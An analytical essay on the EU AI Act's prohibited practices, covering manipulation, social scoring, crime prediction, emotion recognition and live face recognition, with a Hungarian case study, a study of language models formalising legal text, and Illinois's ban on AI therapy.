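Point (b) protects people who are easier to exploit because of their age, a disability or a specific social or economic situation. Like point (a), it requires distorted behaviour and significant harm, but it does not require a particular technique or an impaired ability to make informed decisions. It covers an AI toy that rewards children for climbing furniture or handling sharp objects, and advertisements for predatory loans aimed at desperate people in poor postcodes. It does not cover an advertiser who selects customers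 by phone model, even though phone models can indicate income. It also does not treat loneliness as a vulnerability, because anyone can be lonely. An app that exploits lonely adults breaks the law only if it meets the stricter conditions of point (a).

### Social scoring

Point (c) applies when an AI system evaluates or classifies people over time, using their social behaviour or their known, inferred or predicted personal characteristics, and the resulting score leads to worse treatment. It covers such treatment only if it occurs in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from, or if it is unjustified or disproportionate to what the person did.

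The score can be a number, a ranking or a label, and one organisation can produce it for another to use. The European Commission expects the score to play a sufficiently important part in the treatment, but it need not be the only cause. Even picking someone out for an extra inspection counts as worse treatment. Rewarding other people can also count, for example by moving them up a housing list.

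The Commission gives the example of a municipality that breaches the social scoring ban by withdrawing benefits from residents with low trustworthiness scores, based partly on late library books and a lack of volunteering. A life insurer also breaks the ban if it sets premiums using unrelated spending data from a customer's bank. Ordinary credit scoring is lawful if the lender relies on income, expenses and other financial circumstances and follows consumer credit law. A car insurer may charge more to a driver whose tracking device records speeding, provided the increase is proportionate to the risk. An online shop may offer faster refunds to customers who rarely return goods.

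The hardest word to apply is "unrelated". The Commission treats a taxpayer's internet connection as unrelated to tax fraud, even though it might predict fraud quite well. The test in the guidelines is whether the data have an apparent connection to the purpose of the score, so a correlation alone is probably not a defence. This restricts machine learning, which often works by finding correlations that nobody can explain.

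According to the Act's preamble, the ban on social scoring should not affect lawful evaluations for a specific purpose. This exception works well for lending, where EU law specifies the relevant data and forbids lenders to take information from social networks. It is riskier when a government does the scoring, because it can ask its parliament to declare the data relevant. SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting benefit fraud, was authorised by statute, but a Dutch court still held it unlawful in 2020. National statutes must comply with EU law, so a government could not legalise every score this way, but claimants might have to challenge the statute before they could rely on the ban.

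Point (c) is partly a condition rather than a ban, because a welfare office can keep its scoring system if it removes the unrelated data and makes the consequences proportionate. The Commission expects providers and deployers to prove that they meet both requirements when an authority inspects them.

### Crime prediction and the word "solely"

Point (d) bans AI systems that assess or predict the risk that a person will commit a criminal offence, if they do so solely by profiling the person or assessing personality traits and characteristics. Profiling is the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, for example to predict their behaviour. These characteristics include nationality, place of birth, debts and type of car. The ban does not apply to a system that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment is already based on objective, verifiable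 facts directly linked to criminal activity.

The European Commission's clearest example of a breach is police predicting terrorism from people's age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status. The ban on crime prediction probably also covers a tool that rates children as future offenders because a sibling or friend has a high score. Police may still use AI to combine number-plate records with local crime forecasts if they already suspect two people of planning an armed robbery because of their verified conversations in online groups for buying weapons. A prison service that bases an early release decision on past offences and conduct in custody may use a risk score to support that decision.

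Several kinds of prediction fall outside point (d) whatever data they use. Police may forecast burglaries by neighbourhood, but a neighbourhood's score becomes part of a personal prediction once the system applies it to a resident. Authorities may score companies for tax fraud and predict administrative offences, such as petty traffic violations. A business that profiles customers to protect its own interests is also normally outside point (d), unless it acts for the police or has a legal duty to look for specific crimes.

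The word "solely" lets a deployer escape the ban by adding other information. A police force with an unlawful profile of age, nationality and address could add one more fact and claim that it no longer relies on the profile alone. The Commission therefore expects any added element to be "real, substantial and meaningful". A criminal record would often meet that standard, and tools for predicting reoffending normally use one. Many of the tools that police and prisons use are therefore probably lawful as high-risk systems, which the Act permits under conditions such as human oversight.

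### One fraud score under all four bans

In a hypothetical case, a city scores everyone on housing benefit for fraud risk. The software uses their income, their rent, discrepancies between their claims and tax records, and missed appointments at the city's health clinic. The city suspends payments to the highest scorers until an inspector visits them. A chatbot on the city's website warns only these people that false claims can lead to prosecution, and offers them a button to withdraw their claims.

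| Ban | Condition | Does the city's system meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation (a) | Manipulative or deceptive technique | Doubtful: the warning is true, but the city hides why only some people see it |
| | Distorted behaviour | Yes, if honest claimants withdraw because they wrongly think they are in trouble |
| | Significant harm | Yes for a family that loses its home, no for someone who reapplies a week later |
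| Exploitation (b) | Vulnerability due to a listed situation | Partly: many claimants are very poor, but the chatbot selects them by score |
| | Distorted behaviour and significant harm | As under (a), but without proof of an impaired decision |
| Social scoring (c) | Evaluation over time from behaviour or characteristics | Yes |
| | Score leads to worse treatment | Yes: the city suspends payments |
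| | Unrelated context | Yes for the clinic appointments, no for income and rent |
| | Unjustified or disproportionate treatment | Probably: the suspension comes before anyone has checked the claim |
| Crime prediction (d) | Risk of a criminal offence | Only if the city is looking for criminal fraud and not for administrative errors |
| | Based solely on profiling or characteristics | Probably not: a discrepancy with tax records is a verifiable fact |

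The city almost certainly breaks the ban on social scoring, which applies if the data come from an unrelated context or the treatment is disproportionate. Both are true here. The city could comply by deleting the clinic data and asking high scorers for documents before it stops their payments. Claimants would be much better off, although the city would still be scoring them.

The crime prediction ban probably does not apply, even though the system is used to find fraudsters. If the city removed the tax discrepancies, the score would become less accurate and more likely to be unlawful. The city could then say it was looking for administrative errors, but EU courts decide for themselves whether an offence is criminal, regardless of how national law labels it.

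The outcome under points (a) and (b) depends mainly on what happened to the people who pressed the button. An authority would have to find claimants who were entitled to the money, then show that the chatbot led them to give it up and that the loss seriously harmed them.

### From the 2021 proposal to the final text

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021) lacked most of the phrases that caused trouble for the city. Parliament and the member states widened the bans considerably during the negotiations but also added some qualifications.

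| Ban | 2021 proposal | Final text | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Subliminal techniques | Adds purposefully manipulative and deceptive techniques | Wider: reaches influence that people notice but cannot resist |
| Manipulation and exploitation | System works "in order to" distort behaviour | Distortion is the objective or the effect | Wider: no need to prove intent |
| | Physical or psychological harm | Significant harm | Wider for financial losses, narrower for minor injuries |
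| Manipulation | No test of informed decision-making | Appreciably impaired ability to make an informed decision | Narrower: one more fact to prove |
| Exploitation | Age or disability | Adds a specific social or economic situation | Wider: reaches predatory lending to the poor |
| Social scoring | Public authorities, or others on their behalf | Anyone | Wider: reaches insurers, lenders and platforms |
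| | Scores for "trustworthiness" | No such limit | Wider: what the score claims to measure no longer matters |
| Crime prediction | High-risk, so lawful under conditions | Unlawful if based solely on profiling or characteristics | Wider: a new ban |

The change to the intent requirement matters most for manipulation. Under the proposal, a provider whose software had learned to manipulate people on its own could have argued that nobody built it to do so. The final text covers that provider too, which greatly increases the number of products that could be banned. The word "significant" and the test of informed decision-making partly offset this increase.

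Some commentators thought even the draft was too broad. The law firm Taylor Wessing, in *Prohibited practices under the draft AI Act*, suggested narrowing or deleting the words on age and disability, because a broad reading might cover social networks that damage teenagers' body image. The legislature kept these words and added poorer people to the groups covered. The standards body ETSI, in *Comments on the European Proposal for the AI Regulation*, asked whether organisations such as credit bureaus would be exempt from the ban on social scoring. The final ban applies to all private companies and doesn't exempt credit bureaus, so ordinary lenders avoid it only if their scoring falls outside its conditions on unrelated data and disproportionate treatment.

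### Whether the conditions leave the bans almost empty

Critics of Article 5 argue that it has so many conditions that it bans hardly anything. A hypothetical example supports their argument. Suppose an authority has a 70% chance of proving each of technique, distortion and harm. If the chances are independent, it will prove all three only 34% of the time. In practice the chances are correlated, because the same evidence, such as an internal message about tricking customers out of their savings, would help prove all three. The combined chance would then be between 34% and 70%, which is still low for a regulator deciding whether to bring a case against a large company.

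In *Human rights and justice must be at the heart*, the AI Act civil society coalition and the #ProtectNotSurveil coalition, whose members include Amnesty International, asked the Commission to use its guidelines to close the gaps. They wanted the Commission to interpret the bans broadly because the bans are meant to prevent harm, but it interpreted them narrowly. On social scoring, however, they got much of what they wanted. The Commission defined social behaviour broadly and counted addresses and types of car as personal characteristics. Its examples of breaches draw on real European cases, including a Polish system for profiling the unemployed and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a tax authority's risk scores helped to drive families into debt.

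The coalitions were less successful on crime prediction. They wanted the ban to include predictions about conduct with administrative consequences, but the Commission left administrative offences out. They also warned that a developer could rebuild an AI system as a set of fixed rules and argue that the Act no longer applied, even though the software did the same thing to the same people. They pointed out that SyRI had looked simple and explainable.

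For the European Commission's first yearly review, its staff sorted 3,791 reports of AI incidents from January 2024 to May 2025. Roughly a fifth either fell under Article 5 or came close enough to need checking, but the Commission does not give a figure for each ban. Its examples of incidents that Article 5 already seemed to cover involve live biometric identification and emotion recognition at work, which fall under other points of the article.

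The review also identified one definite gap. Points (a) and (b) apply only to systems that distort people's behaviour. They do not cover AI systems that make sexual images of real people without consent, however severe the harm, because these systems do not manipulate their victims into doing anything. Lowering the harm threshold would not have closed the gap, and the EU closed it with a separate ban.

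The argument for these conditions is that each protects a practice worth keeping. Without the harm requirement, point (a) could ban phishing drills that trick employees in order to train them. Without the requirement that treatment be unrelated or disproportionate, point (c) would ban credit scores and higher premiums for reckless drivers. If point (d) covered every prediction about a person, detectives could not use software to assess a suspect they had good evidence against.

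However, ordinary advertising does not seem to need the harm threshold to protect it. The EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices already forbids traders to mislead or pressure consumers into purchases they would not otherwise have made. It requires no proof of significant harm, and advertising has continued. Point (a) therefore adds little except larger fines against a dishonest shop. It adds more where consumer law does not apply, for example when a manipulative chatbot damages someone's health without selling them anything, or when an authority wants to stop a supplier before anyone uses the product.

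A better argument for the threshold is that a company should not be fined 7% of its turnover for tricking someone out of two euros. But 7% is the maximum, and authorities must consider how serious a breach is when they set a fine. The legislature could have banned manipulation that causes any real harm, exempted training exercises and medical treatment, and imposed small fines for minor breaches. That would have had a larger chilling effect, because more companies would have had to worry about whether their persuasion counted as manipulation.

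The word "solely" is harder to defend, because the exclusion in point (d) already exempts tools that help detectives assess a suspect they have evidence against. Deleting the word would keep that exemption and stop police from escaping the ban by adding one fact to a profile. It could also ban tools that help judges and prison services decide on bail and early release, which the exclusion doesn't cover because they predict future crimes rather than assess someone's involvement in a known one. A legislature that wanted to keep such tools could name them in an exception, but would then have to defend them openly.

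### Enforcement and court rulings

The Future of Privacy Forum reported in early 2026 that no authority had announced any action under Article 5. Member states told the Commission, for its first review, that their enforcement mechanisms were not yet working. The main enforcement chapter took effect only in August 2026, which gave authorities about four months to use it by December.

Responsibility for enforcing the bans is also scattered. An Irish bill published in February 2026 would divide it among several bodies, including the central bank, the workplace relations commission, the media regulator and the data protection authority. Specialists may understand their own sectors better, but a system like the invented city's could end up with no regulator responsible for it.

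The rulings closest to points (c) and (d) were made under other laws. In the SCHUFA case of 2023, the Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score can be an automated decision under EU data protection law, even though another company decides whether to lend. That law restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and the Court held that the restriction could apply despite the lender's formal role. The Court might be equally strict with a police force that adds a token fact to a profile to avoid the ban in point (d). But "solely" in data protection law concerns human involvement in a decision, while in point (d) it concerns the information behind a prediction, so the SCHUFA ruling does not settle how the Court would read the ban.

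## The EU's bans on emotion recognition and live face recognition

The other four bans in the original Article 5 concern biometric data, meaning measurements of a person's body or behaviour, such as the shape of a face or a way of walking. Point (e) forbids building face recognition databases by indiscriminate scraping. Point (f) forbids emotion recognition at work and in education, and point (g) forbids using biometric data to sort people by race, religion and similar traits. Point (h) forbids live face recognition for law enforcement in public places. Unlike the ban on manipulation, none of these points requires an authority to prove harm. The legislature instead narrowed them by place, purpose and user, and listed exceptions.

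Limiting a ban to certain contexts leaves people outside those contexts freer than an exception would. A shop that reads its customers' emotions is outside point (f) and needs no justification under Article 5, whereas an employer that reads its staff's emotions has to show a medical or safety reason. The difference is greater for live face recognition, where police who rely on an exception normally need prior approval from a court or an independent authority, but a shopping centre that looks for shoplifters on its own behalf needs none under Article 5.

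### Emotion recognition at work and in education

The Act's preamble gives two reasons for the ban on emotion recognition in point (f). The first is that the science is doubtful, because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations. The second is that workers and students are in a weak position to object. Only the second explains why the ban covers just workplaces and education, since software that misreads emotions in an office will also misread them in a shop.

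Point (f) does not mention biometric data, but the European Commission reads it as covering only systems that use such data, because the Act defines emotion recognition systems that way. The ban therefore covers software that infers anger from someone's typing rhythm, but not from the words they type. This keeps ordinary text analysis lawful, but it also makes it easy to switch to a method the ban doesn't cover. An employer cannot legally track a team's mood from voices and faces in video meetings, but could apparently get a similar result by running the transcript through a text model, though data protection law might still prohibit that.

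The Commission's guidelines settle many of the harder cases.

| System | Lawful under point (f)? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Detects fatigue in pilots or drivers | Yes | Fatigue is a physical state, not an emotion |
| Counts how often newsreaders smile | Yes | A smile is only an expression; concluding that the newsreader is happy would be an inference about emotion |
| Infers the tone of an article from its text | Yes | It uses no biometric data |
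| Detects anger in the voices of a call centre's customers | Yes | The customers are not its workers |
| Detects anger in the voices of call-centre staff | No | The staff are at work |
| Does the same purely to train staff | Yes, if the results stay away from personnel managers and do not affect the job | The Commission's interpretation |
| Tracks students' eyes in an online exam | Yes, unless it also infers anxiety | Where someone looks is not an emotion |
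| Reads a language learner's emotions in an app | Yes if the learner chose the app, no if a school requires it | Only the school is an educational institution |
| Measures employees' stress | No, unless stress creates a specific danger, as with dangerous machinery | The safety exception |
| Looks for burnout or depression in staff | No | General wellbeing is not a medical reason |

The call-centre cases are harder to separate in practice than in the table, because every call includes both the customer's voice and the employee's. The European Commission tolerates some incidental scanning of workers. A system that looks for aggressive fans in a stadium will also scan the security guards, but it stays lawful if the deployer takes precautions and the guards suffer no disadvantage. A call centre could probably rely on the same reasoning. But a record of which calls made customers angry also shows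 which employees handled them. A manager could use it to rate staff without inferring what they felt, so point (f) would not apply.

Point (f) makes exceptions only for medical and safety reasons, so its wording does not support the permission for staff training. A company that relies on this permission risks a court reading the ban more strictly.

The Commission interprets the listed exceptions narrowly. Therapeutic use means using certified medical devices, and safety means protecting life and health, so an employer cannot use the safety exception to catch thieves. Even a permitted system must be strictly necessary, and the employer may not reuse its data to judge performance. Point (f) has no exception for consent, so a company cannot offer burnout screening even to employees who want it. The ban is too broad for those employees, but an exception for volunteers would be easy to abuse,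 because few people feel free to refuse an offer from their boss.

Because the ban covers only work and education, it also leaves out people whom its own rationale would protect. A suspect in a police interview has less power than most employees, yet police may use emotion recognition on him under the rules for high-risk systems. The legislature chose two easily recognised settings over a general test of unequal power, which would have covered police interviews but been much vaguer.

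### Scraped faces and biometric sorting

Point (e) bans AI systems that create or expand face recognition databases by scraping faces from the internet or security-camera footage without a specific target. A company breaks the ban if it collects faces from social media so that its clients can upload a stranger's photograph and look for a match. Police may scrape for images of one criminal or a defined group of trafficking victims. But anyone who scrapes one group after another until they have the equivalent of an untargeted database also breaks the ban.

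The ban does not cover voice samples, or a database completed before February 2025 that nobody has expanded by such scraping since. Its boundary is also unclear for AI developers. According to the guidelines, a database need only be usable for face recognition to count, even if it has other purposes. But they exempt collections of faces for training AI models if nobody identifies the people in them. The same portraits could serve both purposes, so whether a developer complies with the ban depends on how it uses them.

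Point (g) applies only to systems that categorise people individually and infer their race, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, sexual orientation or sex life. It bans deducing someone's religion from their face, but not estimating their age or sorting photographs by eye colour. Filters that show shoppers how a product would look on them are normally lawful too.

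The ban's exception for datasets allows work that would otherwise be prohibited. For example, a developer has to label faces by ethnicity to check whether a training set contains too few from one ethnic group. The exception covers labelling or filtering "lawfully acquired biometric datasets", and adds "or categorising of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". This last phrase is badly drafted because it leaves unclear whether the police must also have acquired their data lawfully.

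### What AI models disagreed about

The ambiguity can be written as two formulas:

- Reading A: exempt = (labelling AND lawfully acquired) OR police categorisation
- Reading B: exempt = lawfully acquired AND (labelling OR police categorisation)

The two readings give different answers only when the police categorise unlawfully acquired data, whether or not they also label it.

Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, looked for such disagreements automatically. They had nine language models each formalise ten provisions of EU law, including Article 5 of the AI Act as a whole. Each formalisation was a tree of yes-or-no conditions, joined by operators such as AND and OR, that ended in one verdict, such as "this practice is prohibited". Another model run matched conditions that meant the same thing in different trees. A solver, a program for checking logical formulas,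 then listed the combinations of facts for which two trees gave different verdicts.

The 90 trees gave 360 pairs, of which 304 overlapped enough for a useful comparison. In about half of these, the two trees agreed on every combination of the facts they shared. The share of a pair's structure that matched had almost no correlation (0.09) with the number of disagreements. Gemini 3.1 Pro's trees differed from the others in 71% of comparisons and Qwen 3.5's in 32%.

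Vernie and Grabmair selected 148 representative disagreements and had Claude Opus 4.6 turn them into short stories. In one, a company called SecureBio sells police forces a system that infers race from people's faces. The system is prohibited under four models' trees and not prohibited under four others, while the ninth model's tree lacks the relevant fork. They traced the split to the clause on law enforcement, which human commentators also disagree about. Four models treated police categorisation as a separate exception, while the other four also required the data to be lawfully acquired.

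This is good evidence that the clause has two plausible readings, but weaker evidence that a lawyer could not choose between them, because the models saw only the text of each article. A lawyer would also consult the Act's preamble, which refers to categorising datasets "acquired in line with Union or national law" and gives the example of sorting images by hair or eye colour. That favours Reading B and casts doubt on whether the exception was meant to let police infer race.

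Some of the disagreements were simply mistakes. In a case about gym contracts, for example, Kimi K2.5 required two conditions where either was enough. Agreement doesn't prove that a provision is clear, because the method cannot detect an error that all the models share. The number of disagreements also doesn't measure how many people a vague clause affects, since a solver counts combinations of facts that may never occur. Each model formalised each provision only once, so a second attempt might not produce the same even split.

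The SecureBio story does not clearly state whether the police acquired the faces lawfully, which is the only point on which the two readings differ. Vernie and Grabmair acknowledge that they did not separately check whether the stories matched the underlying logic. The method is therefore most useful as an easy way to find suspicious wording before a law passes. The drafters could have ruled out Reading A by exempting "labelling, filtering or categorising lawfully acquired biometric datasets, including by the police".

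### What "real-time" and "remote" leave out

Point (h) bans the use of "real-time" remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces for law enforcement. It covers recognition by voice or gait as well as by face. Unlike San Francisco's ordinance, it does not forbid police from owning the technology. In one of the European Commission's examples, police install cameras capable of live face recognition near places of worship, doctors' offices and bars popular with LGBT people. Installing them does not break the ban, but using them to identify passers-by indiscriminately does.

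Identification is remote if it compares people with a database without their active involvement, typically at a distance. This excludes the face-unlock phones that caused trouble in San Francisco, because the owner presents his face to the device. Passport gates and face-scan metro tickets are excluded for similar reasons. The Commission also does not treat a system as remote if people at a nuclear plant step up to an obvious camera to be checked, and the system then compares those it refuses with a terrorist watchlist. A sign about a camera is not enough to make the people who walk past it active participants.

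"Real-time" includes short delays, so police cannot avoid the ban by waiting a minute. The Act sets no number of minutes, but the Commission's rule of thumb is that a delay is long enough to fall outside "real-time" if the person has probably left the place. Police who scan everyone entering a concert are identifying people live. If they instead film the entrance and search the recording after a fight, the search is lawful under the Act as a high-risk use, with extra safeguards.

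The ban on live face recognition in point (h) applies only in physical spaces open to an undetermined number of people. This includes a concert hall that sells tickets but excludes chat rooms, prisons and border checkpoints. The ban also depends on the purpose. A shopping centre may look for shoplifters on its own behalf without breaking the ban, but not on behalf of the police and under their instructions. Data protection law restricts some of these private uses. The Dutch data protection authority, for example, stopped a supermarket from using live face recognition against shoplifters.

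### When police may identify people live

Point (h) allows live identification for three purposes, if it is strictly necessary.

| Purpose | Limits | Example from the guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Finding victims and missing people | Specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or a missing person | A kidnapper is moving a child by car |
| Preventing an attack | A specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack | A man with a knife is running through a park and shouting extremist slogans |
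| Finding suspects and offenders | One of 16 listed types of crime, with a maximum sentence of at least four years | An attacker is escaping after killing 12 people at a Christmas market |

Police may use live identification for these purposes only if their member state has passed a law allowing it. Each state may permit fewer uses than the Act does, or none. Without such a law, the ban is complete, and police may not identify people live even to find a kidnapped child.

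Once such a law exists, the police must assess the system's effects on fundamental rights and register it in a non-public section of an EU database. They must then ask a court or an independent authority to approve each use, with limits on the time, the area and the people they are looking for. In an emergency, they may start before getting approval but must apply for it within 24 hours. If the court or authority refuses, they must stop at once and delete the data and results. They must report every use to two supervisory authorities, and may not make a decision that has adverse legal effects on someone based only on a match.

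The police must also be looking for specific people. In one of the European Commission's examples, they park a camera van outside a football stadium and compare fans with a general watchlist of suspects and vulnerable people. This is unlawful because nothing links the people on the watchlist to the match, even though some of them would qualify for a search. Police may use live face recognition to look for a wanted drug trafficker at a festival if they have his photograph and reason to believe he will be there. Burglary is not on the Act's list of offences, so they may not use it to search a neighbourhood for a burglar, even if they have a good description of him.

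An example with invented numbers shows why this condition matters. Suppose 100,000 people pass the cameras at a festival, and the software wrongly matches a face to a given photograph once in a million comparisons. A search for one suspect then produces 0.1 false alerts on average. If the suspect has an even chance of attending, and the software would recognise him nine times out of ten, the search also produces 0.45 correct alerts on average, so about four in five alerts are correct. A search for 1,000 people on a watchlist produces 100 false alerts on average. If five of those people attend, it also produces 4.5 correct alerts, so about one alert in 23 is correct.

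### Hungary's law on banned assemblies

In March 2025, weeks after point (h) took effect, Hungary passed amendments that tested the limits of point (h). Its parliament changed the law on assemblies to prohibit events that violate the country's child protection legislation, which made it possible to ban Pride marches. People who attend banned events can be fined up to 550 euros, according to Biometric Update's *Hungary to use FRT for LGBTQ surveillance*. Police could previously use face recognition only for petty offences punishable by custody, according to *Hungary’s new biometric surveillance laws violate the AI Act* by EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups. The amendments extended this power to all petty offences, including jaywalking.

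If Hungarian police used live face recognition to identify marchers, they would almost certainly break the ban. A march takes place in public, the marchers do not present their faces to a camera, and attending a banned event is not on the Act's list of serious crimes. Hungary's best argument would be that attendance is too minor to be a criminal offence, so identifying marchers is not law enforcement. Accepting that argument would have the absurd result of protecting suspected armed robbers better than peaceful marchers. The argument would probably fail, because Hungary's label for the offence would not bind EU courts, and the Act's definition of law enforcement also includes guarding against threats to public security.

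The dispute is about timing. A Commission spokesperson told Euronews (2025) that legality would depend on whether police used the software live or after the event. Rights groups, however, called the planned use real-time identification in a letter quoted in Biometric Update's *Hungary law permitting live facial recognition at outlawed Pride event challenged*, and urged the Commission to start proceedings against Hungary. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee (2025), a human rights organisation, later wrote that authorities may identify participants in near-real time, but that statement does not document a case in which police did so.

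Police could therefore film a march, wait until everyone has gone home, and search the recording without breaking point (h). Six weeks before the Hungarian vote, the European Commission published guidelines with almost the same example, in which police look for the organiser of an unannounced protest by comparing street-camera footage with photographs from social media. The Act does not prohibit this, because the search is retrospective.

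Limiting the ban to "real-time" identification is a poor way to protect free assembly. The Act's preamble justifies the ban partly by the fear that live surveillance will keep people away from demonstrations, but the prospect of a later search could do the same, since a marcher identified hours afterwards can still be fined. The limit is well suited to another danger of live identification, which is that police may act on a false match before anyone has checked it.

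Other law covers part of the gap. The Commission based its protest example on *Glukhin v Russia*, a 2023 case in which the European Court of Human Rights ruled that using face recognition to identify a protester, live or afterwards, was disproportionate when he posed no risk to public order. The European Convention on Human Rights, which the court applied, also binds Hungary. But a marcher would probably have to challenge the police under general principles of privacy and proportionality, which is slower and less certain than a challenge under a flat ban.

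Despite the threat and a police ban, a record crowd joined the 2025 march. The organisers put it at 350,000 to 400,000, according to Czene (2026) in *A rendőrség feltehetőleg a kormányváltás miatt nem tiltotta meg a Budapest Pride-ot*. It is unknown how many others stayed at home. After a change of government, police allowed the June 2026 march, although the law behind the earlier ban was still in force. Meduza's *Hungary’s parliament removes Viktor Orbán-era LGBTQ ‘propaganda’ restrictions* (2026) reports that parliament removed the "propaganda" restrictions from the child protection law in October 2026. This should remove the main ground for banning Pride, but it would not by itself take away the power to use face recognition for every petty offence.

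### Whether the exceptions swallow the rule

Days before the 2025 march, the watchdog group AlgorithmWatch and other organisations launched a petition for a full ban on face recognition in public spaces. Its press release, *Biometric anti-queer hostility in Hungary* (2025), presented the march as a reason for the ban. Some features of point (h) support the demand. The list of crimes includes drug trafficking and participation in a criminal organisation, which police routinely investigate. The four-year threshold is also a weak filter, because it applies to the maximum sentence for the offence and not the sentence the suspect is likely to receive.

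The exceptions also give police a reason to build permanent camera networks. A force cannot find a kidnapped child within hours if it has to install the cameras first. Once the network exists, only a legal procedure prevents wider use, and outsiders cannot easily check whether police follow it. The systems are listed in a register closed to the public, and the Commission's annual reports contain only aggregated figures. An inventory like San Francisco's would not help, because the equipment is lawful.

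The case for the exceptions is strongest when speed matters. If a kidnapper is driving a child towards the border, searching a recording the next day is too late to help, and an absolute ban would stop the police from using a tool that might find her. The other safeguards also limit the harm to passers-by, if courts take them seriously. An authority that approves every request would make these safeguards a formality, and a prosecutor who supervises the investigation is not independent enough to decide.

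However, Hungary's law is a poor argument against the three exceptions because it did not depend on them. Without them, the police could still have filmed a march and searched the recording later. The definition narrows the ban more than the exceptions do, because it leaves out recordings, borders and private businesses. None of these uses needs the approval that point (h) requires for a live search for a kidnapping victim.

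A full ban on face recognition in public spaces would close the gap for recordings, but it could stop detectives from comparing street-camera footage of a murderer with police photographs. Extending the list of 16 crimes to recordings would be less drastic, though police could no longer use face recognition to identify a burglar or someone who smashed windows during a march. A better rule would allow later searches for a longer list of crimes that includes burglary and serious property damage, and forbid them for petty offences and for merely attending an assembly. It would have protected the Hungarian marchers whether the police searched during the march or a week later.

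## Illinois's ban on AI therapy

In August 2025, Illinois enacted the *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, which forbids anyone to "provide, advertise, or otherwise offer" therapy to the public in the state, including through internet-based AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The ban is tied to a profession, unlike the EU's ban on emotion recognition, which applies only in certain places.

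A company can break this rule without intending or causing any harm, and it cannot make an AI therapist lawful by proving that it works. The regulator, the Illinois Department of Financial and Professional Regulation (IDFPR), can impose a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per violation after a hearing. The amount depends on the harm and the circumstances, but the Act does not define what counts as one violation. The maker of an app with 2,000 customers in Illinois could face a maximum penalty of $10,000 if offering the app is one violation, or $20 million if each customer counts separately.

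IDFPR (2025) justified the Act partly with a news report about a therapist chatbot that advised a fictional user with a past addiction to take "a small hit of meth". The department worked on the Act with lawmakers and the state chapter of the National Association of Social Workers. Many social workers provide therapy, so a profession that competes with the banned products helped shape the ban. This may help explain why the Act regulates who conducts therapy rather than how well the therapy works, though it doesn't make the ban wrong.

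### What counts as therapy

The Act defines therapy as services "provided to diagnose, treat, or improve" someone's mental or behavioural health. The word "improve" makes the definition very broad. The ban applies to unlicensed people as well as software, so a literal reading covers a yoga teacher who offers classes to relieve stress.

The ban has three exceptions. Religious counselling is exempt if it is explicitly faith-based and nobody presents it as clinical. So is peer support in which people who have lived through mental illness or addiction encourage others without clinical intervention. Neither exception covers a chatbot, because it is not a member of the clergy and has no such experience. The third exempts self-help materials and educational resources that are open to anyone and do not "purport to offer therapy".

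The self-help exception is circular. If "therapy" in the exception has the Act's meaning, an app that promises to improve its users' mental health purports to offer therapy, even if it never uses the word, and the exception protects very little. If "therapy" has its everyday meaning, the exception protects any self-help app that avoids the word. Mario Treto, who heads the regulator, said he would look at "the letter of the law", according to the Daily Herald's *Illinois bans AI therapy as some states begin to scrutinize chatbots*, but the Act's wording supports both readings.

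The Act's definition of a licensed professional includes psychologists, counsellors and music therapists but excludes physicians. Legal Theory Blog's *Gilly on Consent to Clinical Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports Travis Gilly's argument that the Act's rules on AI therefore bind a psychiatric nurse but not a psychiatrist. Read literally, the exclusion would also stop psychiatrists from offering therapy at all, since only a "licensed professional" may conduct it. The legislature cannot have wanted that, and a court would almost certainly avoid that reading, but a sentence exempting physicians from the whole Act would have been safer.

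### What therapists may delegate to AI

Licensed professionals may use AI for administrative work, such as scheduling and billing, and for what the Act calls supplementary support, such as keeping notes, finding trends in anonymised data and organising referrals. They remain fully responsible for the results. If they record or transcribe a session and use AI for supplementary support, they must first tell the client in writing what the tool is for and get the client's consent. Accepting a general terms-of-use agreement does not count as consent.

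Therapists may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions, communicate therapeutically with clients, or detect emotions or mental states. They may let it draft a treatment plan only on the condition that they review and approve the plan.

The rule on detecting emotions is broader than the EU's because it has no medical exception and applies even when no biometric data is used. It seems to forbid a therapist from running her session notes through software that flags signs of suicidal thinking, even if she checks every alert herself. The rule on therapeutic communication stops her from giving clients a chatbot to practise with between sessions, because such communication includes offering reassurance or empathy to someone in distress.

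### One exercise in three products

Suppose three products offer the same exercise to someone who lies awake worrying. The user writes down the worry, estimates how likely it is to come true, and tries to think of a more realistic outcome.

The first product, an app sold as an AI therapist, is plainly unlawful because its maker advertises and provides therapy that no licensed person conducts. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, asked in the Daily Herald whether companies could comply by adding a disclaimer. The Act does not mention disclaimers, and a small-print disclaimer is unlikely to help an app with "therapist" in its advertising.

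The second is a wellness app that calls the exercise a worry diary. Axios' *Illinois blocks AI from being your therapist* (2025) reports that the Act does not ban wellness apps such as Calm, which guides users through meditation. A recorded meditation fits the self-help exception easily. An app that asks about the worry and responds to the answer is a harder case, because it resembles a service more than "materials".

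The third is a general chatbot. Its provider supplies it for writing, programming and many other tasks, so it is probably not "provided to" improve anyone's mental health, even though the provider knows that many users confide in it. The ban appears to depend on intended purpose, with no provision for reasonably foreseeable misuse. The chatbot can therefore suggest the same exercise in the same words as the banned app. The answer could change if the chatbot claims to be a therapist. On a platform where users write their own characters, it is also unclear whether the company or the character's author is offering the therapy.

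### Withdrawals and new labels

Ash, an app marketed as the first AI designed for therapy, blocked new users in Illinois soon after the Act passed. According to *People are talking to this AI startup's cartoon panda* (Shastri, 2025), these users saw a message asking them to email their legislators. In it, Ash's developer complained that "misguided legislation" had banned apps like Ash while leaving unregulated chatbots free to cause harm.

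Earkick, whose chatbot looks like a cartoon panda, stayed in Illinois and in September 2025 changed the chatbot's description from "empathetic AI counselor" to "chatbot for self care". The company had at first avoided calling the panda a therapist, then adopted the word after users put it in their reviews, so that the app would appear in searches. Shastri mentions no change in what the chatbot does. Earkick's chief executive said that the company does not diagnose anyone, but the Illinois definition also covers treating and improving mental health, so that defence is incomplete.

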